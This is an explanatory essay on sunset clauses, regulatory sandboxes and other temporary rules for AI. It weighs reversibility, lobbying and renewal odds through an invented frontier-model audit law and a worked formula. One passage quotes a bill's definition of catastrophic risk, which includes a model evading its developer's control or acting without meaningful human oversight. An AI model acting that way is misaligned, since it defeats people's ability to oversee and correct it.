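# Sunset Clauses, Regulatory Sandboxes and Other Temporary Rules for AI

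## What makes a rule reversible, and the tools that try to

A temporary rule is a law, regulation or official permission that stops applying on a set date unless someone with the authority to extend it does so. The best-known kind is the sunset clause, which ends a law on a date given in its own text. The regulatory sandbox, a newer tool, is a supervised programme in which selected firms try out products for a limited time, sometimes with relief from rules that bind everyone else. Both were first used in other fields. Legislators have adopted them for artificial intelligence because they have to write rules now for systems whose abilities in a few years nobody can confidently predict, and a mistaken rule seems less harmful if it expires.

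Whether it really is cheaper depends on how hard the rule is to undo.

### Why the power to repeal a law is not enough

A legislature can repeal any law it has passed, so every statute is reversible in principle. Some members of the first US Congress made this argument when they debated whether a law on import duties needed an end date. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal, and James Madison's proposal for an end date won. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen recounts the debate and argues that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is that a temporary law ends if nobody acts.

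That difference can decide whether a rule survives, because a sunset clause leaves legislative inertia as strong as before but makes it work against the rule. Suppose the House wants to keep a rule and the Senate wants to drop it. If the rule is permanent, it stays, because repeal needs both chambers. If it expires this year, it lapses, because renewal also needs both. Gersen argues that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law, so in the year of expiry a temporary law takes more political effort to keep than a permanent one.

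Inertia can keep a rule in place even when no lobby defends it. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* relates that from 1264 the University of Oxford made candidates for the Master of Arts swear never to be reconciled with Henry Symeonis. An attempt to drop the oath failed in 1651. By the time the university abolished it in 1827, nobody there understood where it had come from.

Most rules do acquire a lobby, though, because people adapt to a rule while it is in force. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told President Roosevelt that every agency should end within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" and did nothing. McMurtry (2002) recounts this in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a history for the Congressional Research Service.

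An audit law for AI would create groups with an interest in keeping it. Audit firms would hire for it, developers would set up compliance departments, and customers might start to ask for a clean report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, anticipates a market for this work. It would require the Comptroller General to report every year on the organisations that verify developers' safety measures, including how many there are and what keeps new ones out. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it went to committee, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records.

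How far people adapt to a rule depends partly on how long they expect it to last, and Gersen gives a simple way to calculate what that duration is worth to them. Suppose a law brings someone a benefit *v* each year, and let δ be the discount factor, the weight that person gives today to a benefit one year away. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), while a law with an end date is worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* and so on up to that date. With δ at 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10 times the yearly benefit, a ten-year law about 6.5 times and a three-year law about 2.7 times. The calculation falsely assumes that nobody repeals or renews laws, but it suggests why people would fight and spend less over a three-year rule than over a ten-year one. When the end date is far off, Gersen expects the affected groups to behave as if the law were permanent.

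How reversible a rule is depends on how large a coalition it takes to undo it, and on how much undoing it would burden those who have adapted to it. An end date directly changes the size of the coalition needed, but it changes the burden only if people believe the rule will end on that date. An end date also creates the risk that the rule will lapse because nobody renews it in time. Bringing it back then takes as large a coalition as passing any other law, and by then the auditors may have found other work.

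### Frontier models, and an invented audit law

Much of the dispute over temporary AI rules concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Legislators need something they can measure, so they define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, uses the same threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

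Legislators have very large harms in mind. "Catastrophic risk" in the House bill means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have played one of a few specified parts in the incident. It might have given help that was not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins its definition in almost the same words. A biased hiring tool would fall outside such a definition, however many people it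 wronged.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and reporting duties for large developers, and Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They test whether a company complies with its own safety standards, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) presents as a strength of the law. However, a company with weak standards can pass by meeting them.

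An invented law along these lines, the Frontier Audit Act, will serve as a running example. It applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Once a year the company must hire an outside auditor to check whether it follows its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither the company nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports to a regulator, which writes the detailed rules on what an audit must cover and can fine a company that skips one. As first drafted, the Act has no end date.

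A legislature that requires audits of AI models trained above a set amount of computation doesn't know whether the audits will catch anything or just become expensive paperwork. The audits could also prove useful while the threshold becomes outdated, because someone has learned to build a dangerous model with less computation.

### What happens if nobody acts

The names of tools that limit how long a rule lasts are a poor guide to how they work, so it is safer to ask what happens if nobody acts. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) lists Kentucky among the states with sunset review in 2010. McMurtry, working from an earlier edition of the same survey, did not count Kentucky because nothing there ended automatically.

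If the Frontier Audit Act had a **sunset clause** ending it on December 31, 2030, developers would owe no audits from January 1 unless the legislature had voted to continue it. The device is old. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit, arguing that it would make legislators debate whether to keep the army, and vote on it in front of their constituents, at least once every two years.

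A **general sunset law** sets a schedule of termination dates for a whole class of agencies, with a review before each date. Colorado passed the first in 1976. The state chapter of Common Cause, a campaign group, promoted the idea after growing frustrated with its efforts to reform regulation. Medical and health groups had united against the bill a month before Governor Lamm signed it, according to the Denver Public Library's index of local newspapers.

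The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process* (2026) describes the state's current procedure. A review office evaluates each agency scheduled to end and reports by October 15 of the year before. If the office wants the agency to continue, it must demonstrate a public need at a hearing. The legislature can then re-establish the agency for up to 15 years, or create a new one for up to 10. If no bill passes, the agency continues for one more year to wind up its affairs, and must refund part of the fee on any licence due to run beyond that year. An advisory committee does not get the extra year and ends on its scheduled date.

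By 1982, 36 states had some form of general sunset law, and by 1990 twelve of them had dropped it. McMurtry quotes a 1990 survey that attributed this to the cost of the reviews, lobbying by vested interests and disappointment that so few agencies had ended, among other reasons. A general sunset law also applies only to the agency. If the audit regulator closed while the Frontier Audit Act stayed in force, developers would still owe audits, but nobody would be there to receive the reports.

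An **expiry date on an agency's regulations** ends the rules made under an Act but leaves the Act in force. McMurtry mentions it as a variant of the same idea. If the regulator's rules on the content of an audit expire, for example, companies must still hire an auditor, but the auditor has no official standard for what to examine. The regulator can usually renew its own rules without going back to the legislature, which makes an accidental gap less likely but also makes it easier to renew the rules without serious review.

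A **mandatory review** requires someone to evaluate a rule by a set date, but whatever the evaluation finds, the rule stays in force unless someone acts to change it. Since 1998, the Federal Communications Commission has had to review its rules for telecommunications providers every two years to determine whether competition has made any of them unnecessary. California's SB 53 requires a yearly assessment of whether its definitions of frontier models and developers are out of date, but the state's Department of Technology can only offer the Legislature guidance on the result, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill.

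The FRONTIER Act pairs a review with a limited power to act on it. At least every two years, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to reconsider the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and could change them by regulation, but only upwards. If developers learned to build catastrophically dangerous models with half the computation, the Under Secretary could record that finding but could not use this power to lower the computing threshold.

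A **pilot** applies a rule to a limited group, place or period to find out whether it works. If nobody acts when the trial ends, the earlier rules apply again. New York passed such a law in 1987 to test cameras in courtrooms. The Frontier Audit Act could start as a pilot covering the two largest developers for two years.

A **regulatory sandbox** usually tests a firm's product. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, proposed the first in November 2015. Its *Regulatory sandbox* paper called it a "safe space" for testing products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the sandbox opened in June 2016 with two six-month test periods a year, and the FCA supported 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*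 (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes by the early 2020s.

Some sandboxes offer only advice, while others grant a waiver, which is official permission not to comply with a specified rule for a limited time. If nobody acts when a firm's test period runs out, the waiver ends and the ordinary rules apply to the firm in full. The sandbox programme itself may have no end date, even if every test in it is temporary.

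The **renewable emergency order** is the shortest-lived of these tools. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding based on current facts. Like a law with a sunset clause, the order expires if no one acts, but a single official can extend it without a legislative vote.

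### Restrictions that end, and exemptions that end

Each of these tools can limit an exemption from a burden just as well as it can limit a burden, though people tend to picture temporary rules as burdens. The examples below are invented, and most are variations on the Frontier Audit Act.

| Tool | Limiting a restriction | Limiting an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The audit duty ends in 2030 | A federal ban on state AI laws ends after three years |
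| General sunset law | The audit regulator closes unless the legislature continues it | An office that grants waivers closes unless the legislature continues it |
| Expiry date on regulations | The list of compulsory tests expires | The exemption for university laboratories expires |
| Mandatory review | The regulator must reassess the audit duty by 2029; the duty stays | The regulator must reassess the university exemption by 2029; the exemption stays |
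| Pilot | Two developers undergo audits for two years | Two developers file shorter reports for two years |
| Regulatory sandbox | Volunteers work under a draft audit standard for six months | A firm offers a product under a six-month waiver |
| Emergency order | The regulator suspends a dangerous model for 45 days | An emergency waiver lets a developer release a model before its audit, for 45 days, to help repair a software flaw |

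The first row matters most in American politics at the moment. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law on the same subject, and preemption can have an end date. Suppose Congress passes a temporary audit duty for AI developers and a temporary ban on state AI laws, then deadlocks in the year both are due to end. Developers no longer owe the federal audit, and the states regain their power to regulate developers. The same deadlock reduces regulation in the first case and allows more of it in the second. A company that opposes both kinds of regulation would want Congress to renew the ban but let the audit duty expire. A voter therefore can't tell whether a bill favors more or less regulation just from knowing that it has a sunset clause.

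A single bill can both impose duties on AI developers and preempt state laws. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, combines safety duties for large developers with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with state laws. The FRONTIER Act also has a preemption clause, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois audit law among its targets.

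People adapt to an exemption just as they adapt to a duty. During three years without state rules, companies would make plans that depended on having none, and state agencies would have little reason to hire anyone who could examine a frontier model. If the ban had only stopped enforcement, a law like the one in Illinois would bind developers again when the ban ended, without a new vote. A state that had never passed such a law would have to write and pass one, and the companies it would cover would be used to operating without it.

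## How to decide whether a rule should be temporary

An end date gives a legislature a second chance to decide on a rule, which is most useful when the first decision was close to a guess. It is of little use if legislators learn nothing in the meantime, or if they learn that the rule is bad and renew it anyway. Whether the Frontier Audit Act should expire therefore depends on how likely it is to be a mistake, and on what the legislature would probably do on the expiry date.

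### What later legislators know

When a decision is hard to reverse and its results are uncertain, being able to decide later has value, which economists call option value. A company that doesn't know whether a mine will be profitable may do better to keep the right to dig and wait. In 2004 Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei applied this idea to lawmaking. In the resulting model, as Fagan and Khan summarise it, lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that they can't recover the cost of making it, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing over time, and its short-term benefits are small.

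The audit law meets some of these conditions. Nobody gets back the months spent drafting it, and audits may be worth more in five years if models become more dangerous. But a legislature that waits may not learn whether audits catch anything, because somebody has to carry them out first. Waiting makes most sense when another state is trying audits, as Illinois will be from 2028. Otherwise the legislature has to pass the law to learn how well it works, and an end date leaves it some freedom to decide later.

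Gersen rests much of his case for temporary laws on this kind of learning. Legislators know at least as much when a law expires as they did when they passed it, so if they use what they know, deciding twice should produce a good policy more often than deciding once. He limits the claim to questions that have a right answer given the facts, such as whether audits find safety failures. If legislators disagree about what they want, more facts may not help. He also expects little gain where the first decision was probably right, since the legislature then has to pass the same law twice, which gives opponents another chance to defeat it. And legislators may examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary, which could cancel the benefit.

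Gersen thinks temporary laws help most with new risks. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so after a vivid disaster the public may demand more regulation than the risk warrants. In 1990, Roger Noll and James Krier suggested one remedy, which is to make the regulatory process so slow that the panic passes first. Gersen replies that politicians often can't resist the pressure to act, and sometimes shouldn't, because the public may have underestimated the danger before the disaster. A temporary law lets them act at once and put off the long-term commitment until people are calmer.

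Gersen also expects lobbyists to give legislators better information when a law is temporary. A large AI developer knows far more than any legislator about what an audit costs. If it exaggerates the cost in 2027 and the real figure comes out, legislators can hold that against it when the law comes up for renewal in 2030. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors provide money in stages and can stop at each one, though he notes that legislators might find it harder than investors to set milestones in advance.

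### Why they may not use it

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) recommends a presumption against temporary laws, though a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Like some members of the first Congress, Kysar relies on lawmakers' power to repeal permanent laws. Her example is a ban on travel to the US by HIV-positive foreigners, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and lifted in 2008, after scientists had come to agree that such travel posed no health risk. The example supports her less than she suggests, because Congress took fifteen years to repeal a mistaken rule.

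Her doubts about learning are harder to answer. Ideally, a legislature would set a law to expire when it starts to do more harm than good, but predicting that date may be impossible or very expensive. The end date can also distort the evidence from the trial. Taxpayers rush to use a temporary tax cut, so it gets a bigger response than a lasting cut would. Companies may respond to a temporary environmental rule by putting off expensive changes in the hope that the rule will lapse. Under a three-year audit law, a developer might hire one compliance officer and wait, which would make the audits look less useful than they would under a law that developers expected to last.

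Kysar also argues that people often underreact to new risks rather than overreact, because they discount evidence against what they already believe, resist giving up what they have, and care more about losses today than losses later. Legislators fought for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the public is more likely to demand too little regulation of a new technology than too much, a sunset on the few rules that pass makes underregulation worse.

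Kysar's main complaint is about lobbying. Congress has repeatedly renewed a package of temporary tax breaks called the "extenders", and each deadline lets legislators seek favors in return for renewal. One lobbyist she quotes described warning the client that permanent extension is a long shot, then going to Congress and getting one more year. "In the end, your client thinks you're a hero", the lobbyist said. When a staffer asked a member of Congress why the extenders weren't permanent, the member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" President Obama's 2011 budget proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, but Senate Republicans wrote to ask him to extend and improve it instead.

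A lobbyist who must come back every few years therefore has a reason to be honest, as Gersen says, but also has more chances to win legislators over. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who else takes part, and few voters follow the renewal of a tax credit. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's case compelling for tax but think she applies it too broadly. The audit law is closer to the experiments for which Kysar softens her presumption. But it regulates a few rich, well-organised companies, and her theory predicts that such groups will do well at every renewal.

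Both sides of this debate have to predict what the legislature will do when a temporary law expires. Jason Oh argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the law lapsed. If the Frontier Audit Act lapses and no earlier law takes its place, developers owe no audits, so a legislator who dislikes audits only has to stall. But suppose the Act had temporarily replaced an older law requiring developers to get a licence before training a large model. Then a lapse would bring back licensing, and the developers themselves would ask for the audits to continue.

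The fallback can also affect how hard people bargain. Dziuda and Loeper (2010) model negotiators whose preferences change over time and whose last agreement stays in force until they reach a new one. Each side resists a compromise that suits it today, because the compromise becomes the starting point for every later negotiation. Even negotiators who want nearly the same thing can act as if they were far apart, and very patient ones can reach complete gridlock. An automatic sunset that always returns policy to the same fallback removes this fear, and under fairly mild conditions everyone is better off on the whole. A senator who would accept audits for now might vote for them if they expired automatically. But in practice, a law that has been in force for three years may change what people want at the next negotiation, even if it expires.

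### A formula for the choice

A short calculation can combine the considerations above. Suppose a rule is good with probability *p* and bad otherwise. A good rule yields a net benefit *B* each year, and a bad rule has a net cost *C* each year. The legislature can make the rule permanent or set it to expire on a date by which everyone can see whether it is good or bad.

If the rule is temporary, the legislature may still get the renewal wrong:

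- *r* is the probability of a mistaken renewal, in which the legislature continues a bad rule;
- *l* is the probability of an accidental lapse, in which a good rule ends because the legislature fails to renew it.

If the rule is permanent, a good rule stays, and the legislature repeals a bad one on the same date with probability *q*.

Until the expiry date the two versions do equally well. In each later year, the temporary rule is worth *p*(1 − *l*)*B* − (1 − *p*)*rC* on average, because good rules yield their benefit only if they survive and bad rules do their damage only if someone renews them. The permanent rule is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*C*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the temporary rule is better only if

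*pBl* < (1 − *p*)*C*(1 − *q* − *r*)

The left side is the average yearly benefit lost when a sunset lets good rules lapse, and the right side is the average yearly harm the sunset prevents. A share 1 − *q* of bad rules would survive if they were permanent and a share *r* if they were temporary, so the sunset removes the difference. If a legislature is just as likely to renew a bad temporary rule as to leave a bad permanent one in place, the right side is zero and a sunset can only do harm.

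The Frontier Audit Act illustrates the choice, using invented numbers. The legislature thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the audits would be worth $10 million a year more than they cost, and a 40 percent chance that they would waste $12 million a year. The law would matter for ten years, until technology overtakes it, and the sunset would fall after three years. If the audits are wasteful, there is only a 10 percent chance that the legislature would repeal a permanent law, but a 70 percent chance that it would renew a temporary one.

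The left side of the inequality is then 0.6 × 10 × *l*, or 6*l*. The right side is 0.4 × 12 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.7), or 0.96. So the sunset is better only if the chance of an accidental lapse is below 16 percent.

Over ten years, the permanent law is worth $15.4 million, with $3.6 million coming from the first three years and $11.8 million from the other seven. The temporary law is worth $17.9 million if it has a 10 percent chance of lapsing by accident, but only $11.6 million if that chance is 25 percent. A legislature that is often deadlocked could therefore do better with a permanent law, even though it thinks there is a 40 percent chance the law is a mistake.

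The 16 percent limit moves a good deal when one of the other numbers changes.

| Change to the example | The sunset wins only if accidental lapse is less likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The audits have an 80% chance of being good | 6% |
| The audits have a 52% chance of being good | 22% |
| The legislature renews 50% of bad temporary laws | 32% |
| The legislature repeals 30% of bad permanent laws | It never wins |

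In the case with a 52 percent chance, the audits would lose $1.6 million over the ten years as a permanent law, so the legislature should reject them. With a sunset and a 10 percent chance of accidental lapse, they would gain $2.9 million. An end date can make a rule worth trying even if it would not be worth adopting permanently, which is the option value in the 2004 model.

In the original example, mistaken renewals cost much more than accidental lapses. The temporary law is worth $17.9 million, but it would be worth $22.1 million if the legislature never let good audits lapse, or $41.4 million if it never renewed bad ones. The damage from accidental lapses is easier to notice, because people who relied on the law will complain, while a law that keeps wasting money causes no event to report.

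All of this depends mostly on the assumption that legislators can tell after three years whether the audits work. That is a strong assumption, especially for a law meant to prevent rare disasters. After three years without a disaster, the audits may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. Suppose legislators learn nothing and so treat good and bad laws alike, repealing 10 percent of permanent laws and letting 30 percent of temporary ones lapse. The permanent audit law is then worth $11.2 million and the temporary one $9.5 million. Without new information, a sunset just makes a law that looks worthwhile on average more likely to end.

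The formula also assumes that:

- **A good rule stays good.** If developers learn to build dangerous models below the computing threshold in year six, a sunset in year three will have come too early to help.
- **The legislature acts on the rule only once.** Real legislatures can repeal a permanent law in any year, which counts in favour of permanence, or give a temporary law a second end date when they renew it, which may count against it.
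- **People respond to both versions in the same way.** If developers prepare less for a law that they expect to end, the temporary audits will be worth less from the start.
- **A lapsed rule has no further effect.** *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can go on affecting how organisations behave after it expires. A developer that has built an audit team might keep it, in which case a lapse would cost less than the formula implies.
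- **Renewal is free.** In the example the sunset gains only $2.5 million over the permanent law when accidental lapse has a probability of 10 percent. A long enough fight over renewal could use that up.

Nobody can measure *p* precisely for a new law, and the chances of lapse and renewal vary between legislatures, though studies of past laws give some idea of their size. The formula is more useful for showing what a supporter of a sunset has to believe. In the base case, they must believe that the legislature would end bad audits at least somewhat more often with a deadline than without one, and would rarely let good audits lapse by accident. Quandt argues similarly in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunset dates become "symbolic deadlines" without credible expiry, serious review and clear accountability.

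The same test applies to exemptions. For a three-year federal ban on state AI laws, *p* is the chance that the ban does more good than harm. An accidental lapse means that Congress deadlocks and a useful ban expires, and a mistaken renewal means that Congress extends a harmful one. With the same numbers, the limit is again 16 percent. A legislator who wants the audit duty to expire because nobody knows whether it works, but wants a permanent ban on state laws, should be able to say which numbers differ. One plausible answer is that rich companies will lobby to extend the ban and end the audits. That would make mistaken renewal more likely for the ban and accidental lapse more likely for the audits, and both changes would weaken the case for a sunset.

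### Whether a sunset helps a bill pass

Legislators often add an end date because they need votes, and they rarely choose one by weighing information and error. The formula leaves out the need for votes because it assumes the law would pass with or without an end date.

*Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) tested whether sunsets help bills pass, using a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31 percent of the bills had some time limit. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that 13 percent of the bills with sunsets became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones.

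That comparison doesn't show that the sunsets caused the difference. Bills that are easy to pass for other reasons, such as routine spending programmes, may tend to have end dates. Or sponsors may add end dates mostly to bills that are unlikely to pass, which would hide some of the effect. To get around this, Fagan and Bilgel looked for what economists call an instrument, something that affects whether a legislator writes a sunset into a bill but doesn't otherwise affect whether the bill passes. They chose the number of children the legislator has.

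With this method, Underhill and Ayres estimate that a sunset increases a bill's chance of passing by an average of 60 percent. If that is a relative increase, a bill with a 5 percent chance would go up to 8 percent. For bills that already include a sunset, the estimate is about 20 percent. They interpret this as the effect of adding another sunset, but it could also mean that sunsets help less in the bills where sponsors use them.

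The instrument is hard to trust. Legislators with more children may be older, more senior or more religious, and may come from different parties and districts. Seniority alone could help a bill through committee. Fagan and Bilgel cite a 2008 article by Ebonya Washington on how daughters affect their legislator fathers, and legislators with more children are more likely to have a daughter. If children influence which bills legislators write or how many allies they have, the estimated effect of the sunset includes some of that influence. The estimate also comes from a single Congress, so it is reasonable evidence that bills with sunsets pass more often, but weak evidence of how much the sunset contributes.

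In the autumn of 2019, Underhill and Ayres recruited 1,639 American adults for an experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant read about one invented bill in Congress, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Each bill took a liberal, neutral or conservative approach. The liberal overdose bill would legalise supervised places to use drugs, the neutral one would train police and paramedics, and the conservative one would increase the penalties for possession.

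The bill also came in one of three forms, assigned at random: no sunset, a standard sunset after five years unless Congress renewed the bill, or a conditional sunset after five years unless the federal health department certified that the bill had worked. Participants then rated their support from 1 to 7. Across all the bills, neither kind of sunset made a significant difference to support. The results differed when Underhill and Ayres split them by participants' politics.

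| Average support, from 1 to 7 | No sunset | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative bill | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal bill | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal bill | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative bill | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals viewed conservative bills more favourably, by a little over half a point, when the bills had a sunset, but conservatives showed no similar shift toward liberal bills. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect and suggest that frequent use of sunsets could gradually make the law more conservative.

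The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only about 60 conservatives read each version of a liberal bill, so the average for each version is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the effect of a standard sunset on these conservatives between a fall of 0.95 points and a rise of 0.60. That range includes the 0.55 rise among liberals, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Underhill and Ayres had not predicted the difference, and they acknowledge that the groups were small and that they did not correct for running many tests. Both bills also had goals that appeal more to liberals, and Republicans controlled the White House and the Senate at the time.

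The experiment does undermine the idea that a sunset makes any bill more acceptable to everybody. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have seen how renewals go and may want an end date for reasons that don't occur to the public. In Congress, one such reason is the budget. Forecasters projected that the 2017 tax law would cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with its sunsets and $2.2 trillion without them. The lower figure helped the bill qualify for a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so its supporters did not have to compromise with Senate Democrats, none of whom voted for it.

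### Trading permanence for passage

A sponsor who accepts a sunset gives up some of the law's expected life for a better chance of passing it. In the audit example with a 25 percent chance of accidental lapse, the permanent version is worth $15.4 million and the temporary one $11.6 million. If the permanent bill has a 30 percent chance of passing, it is worth $4.6 million to its sponsor on average. The temporary bill needs a chance of just under 40 percent to be worth as much. So the sponsor should accept a sunset, even though it makes the law worse, if it raises the chance of passage by at least about a third. The 60 percent increase that Fagan and Bilgel estimate would be more than enough, if it is real and applies to a bill like this one.

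Opponents may be easy to persuade if they expect the audits to lapse, because a law that ends soon will, in their view, do less damage, and a future deadlock would end the audits. They gain nothing from the end date, and have no reason to vote for the audits, if they are sure that the legislature will renew them. The sunset that wins the most votes is therefore likely to be one that puts a good law at real risk of lapsing. A sponsor who plans to remove the sunset later has to hope that opponents haven't guessed the plan.

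Some of the work also falls on people who took no part in the deal. Gersen expects a temporary law to be easier to pass the first time, but he thinks that with a term as short as three years, passing and renewing it probably takes more effort than passing a permanent law once. The sponsor gets credit when the law passes, but a later legislature, possibly with a different majority, has to find the time and votes to renew it.

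## How often temporary laws lapse: the studies

Researchers have mostly counted how many agencies, laws or regulations reached an expiry date and how many of those ended. A legislature choosing between a temporary and a permanent law also needs to know how often legislatures renew bad laws and how often they let good ones lapse by accident. The existing studies don't measure either directly, because researchers would first have to decide which of several hundred laws were good.

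### State agencies

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 sunset reviews in 11 American states between 2005 and 2014. About one in five of the boards and laws under review ended.

| State | Reviews | Ended | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Eight other states | 105 | 8 | 8% |
| All eleven | 505 | 104 | 21% |

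Ohio accounts for three-quarters of the endings because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to 11 percent. In Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware, 48 reviews led to no endings. The figures are rough because Baugus and Bose chose states to represent different kinds of review and took the numbers from whatever each state published. Nevada's figures come from a summary of recommendations, which the legislature may not have followed.

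There are fewer figures on how many renewals came with amendments. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 reviews, a sample they call "nonscientific but suggestive". Five boards or laws continued with no significant changes, seven continued with changes or recommendations, two ended, and legislators postponed one decision. Maryland's Office of Cemetery Oversight continued with 19 changes or recommendations, and Nevada's Alfalfa Seed Advisory Board continued with none.

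Texas has kept count for longer. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. The state has 134 bodies on its schedule and usually renews an agency for 12 years at a time, according to the commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 42 agencies and programmes abolished outright, or 7 percent of reviews. It lists another 54 abolished with their work transferred or merged, which brings the total to 16 percent.

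Both percentages understate how often expiry ends a body, because the 603 reviews include bodies with no expiry date, such as river authorities. In the 2024–25 round, nine of the 12 bodies under review could not be abolished through expiry, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's reports page. One of the other three, the Texas Lottery Commission, ended because the legislature declined to pass a bill to continue it, but a separate bill moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department.

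Renewal can also change an agency a good deal, which a count of endings alone would not show. In 2023 the Texas legislature passed all 15 bills from that round of reviews, and they contained 159 changes to the law, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025).

Baugus and Bose think such changes are the main reason legislatures keep sunset reviews. They concluded that the reviews give legislatures, many of them part-time, some power over agencies that answer to the governor. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that with a sunset approaching "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". Baugus and Bose had expected legislators to use the threat of termination to get favours from the industries concerned. They found only weak signs of this, though their measures were indirect, such as whether party leaders sat on the committee that decides.

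Giving legislators more influence doesn't necessarily improve agencies. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used the reviews to make government bigger. It proposes repealing the "must pass" provision of the sunset statute. When a bill has to pass for an agency to continue, legislators can attach amendments that might fail on their own.

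The Texas commission estimates that its work has saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it has cost, but these figures are largely forecasts. In 2025 it predicted net savings of $135 million over five years, including $147 million from a plan to place prisoners in rehabilitation programmes faster. The legislature continued the prison department, which is responsible for that plan, for another 12 years. In a 2009 dissertation, Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

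Some states have repealed their sunset laws. Baugus and Bose list Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wyoming as having done so by 2010, and Florida followed in 2011. (The 1990 survey mentioned earlier counted twelve states that had dropped theirs, so the two surveys must classify states differently.) Baugus and Bose suggest that the first few rounds of review may deal with the worst problems, leaving less to gain from later rounds. A Texas senator who had served twice on the state's sunset commission proposed abolishing it for much the same reason.

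### Federal programmes with expired authorisations

Congress often authorises spending on a programme until a set date, then keeps funding the programme after that date. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on budgets, has to list these cases every year. The CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorisations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. The CBO matched 512 of them to funding for that year, totalling $494 billion. The table compares these figures with those in *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* and the edition for fiscal year 2024.

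| Fiscal year | Expired authorisations | Matched to current funding | Amount of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,108 | 428 | $510 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

Funding continues because two kinds of law can govern a federal programme. One creates the programme and defines its powers, often with no end date. The other, an authorisation of appropriations, is Congress's guidance to the committees that allocate money on how much to provide. When only the second expires, the programme still legally exists. House and Senate rules can block funding for a programme without a current authorisation, but both chambers have often waived those rules.

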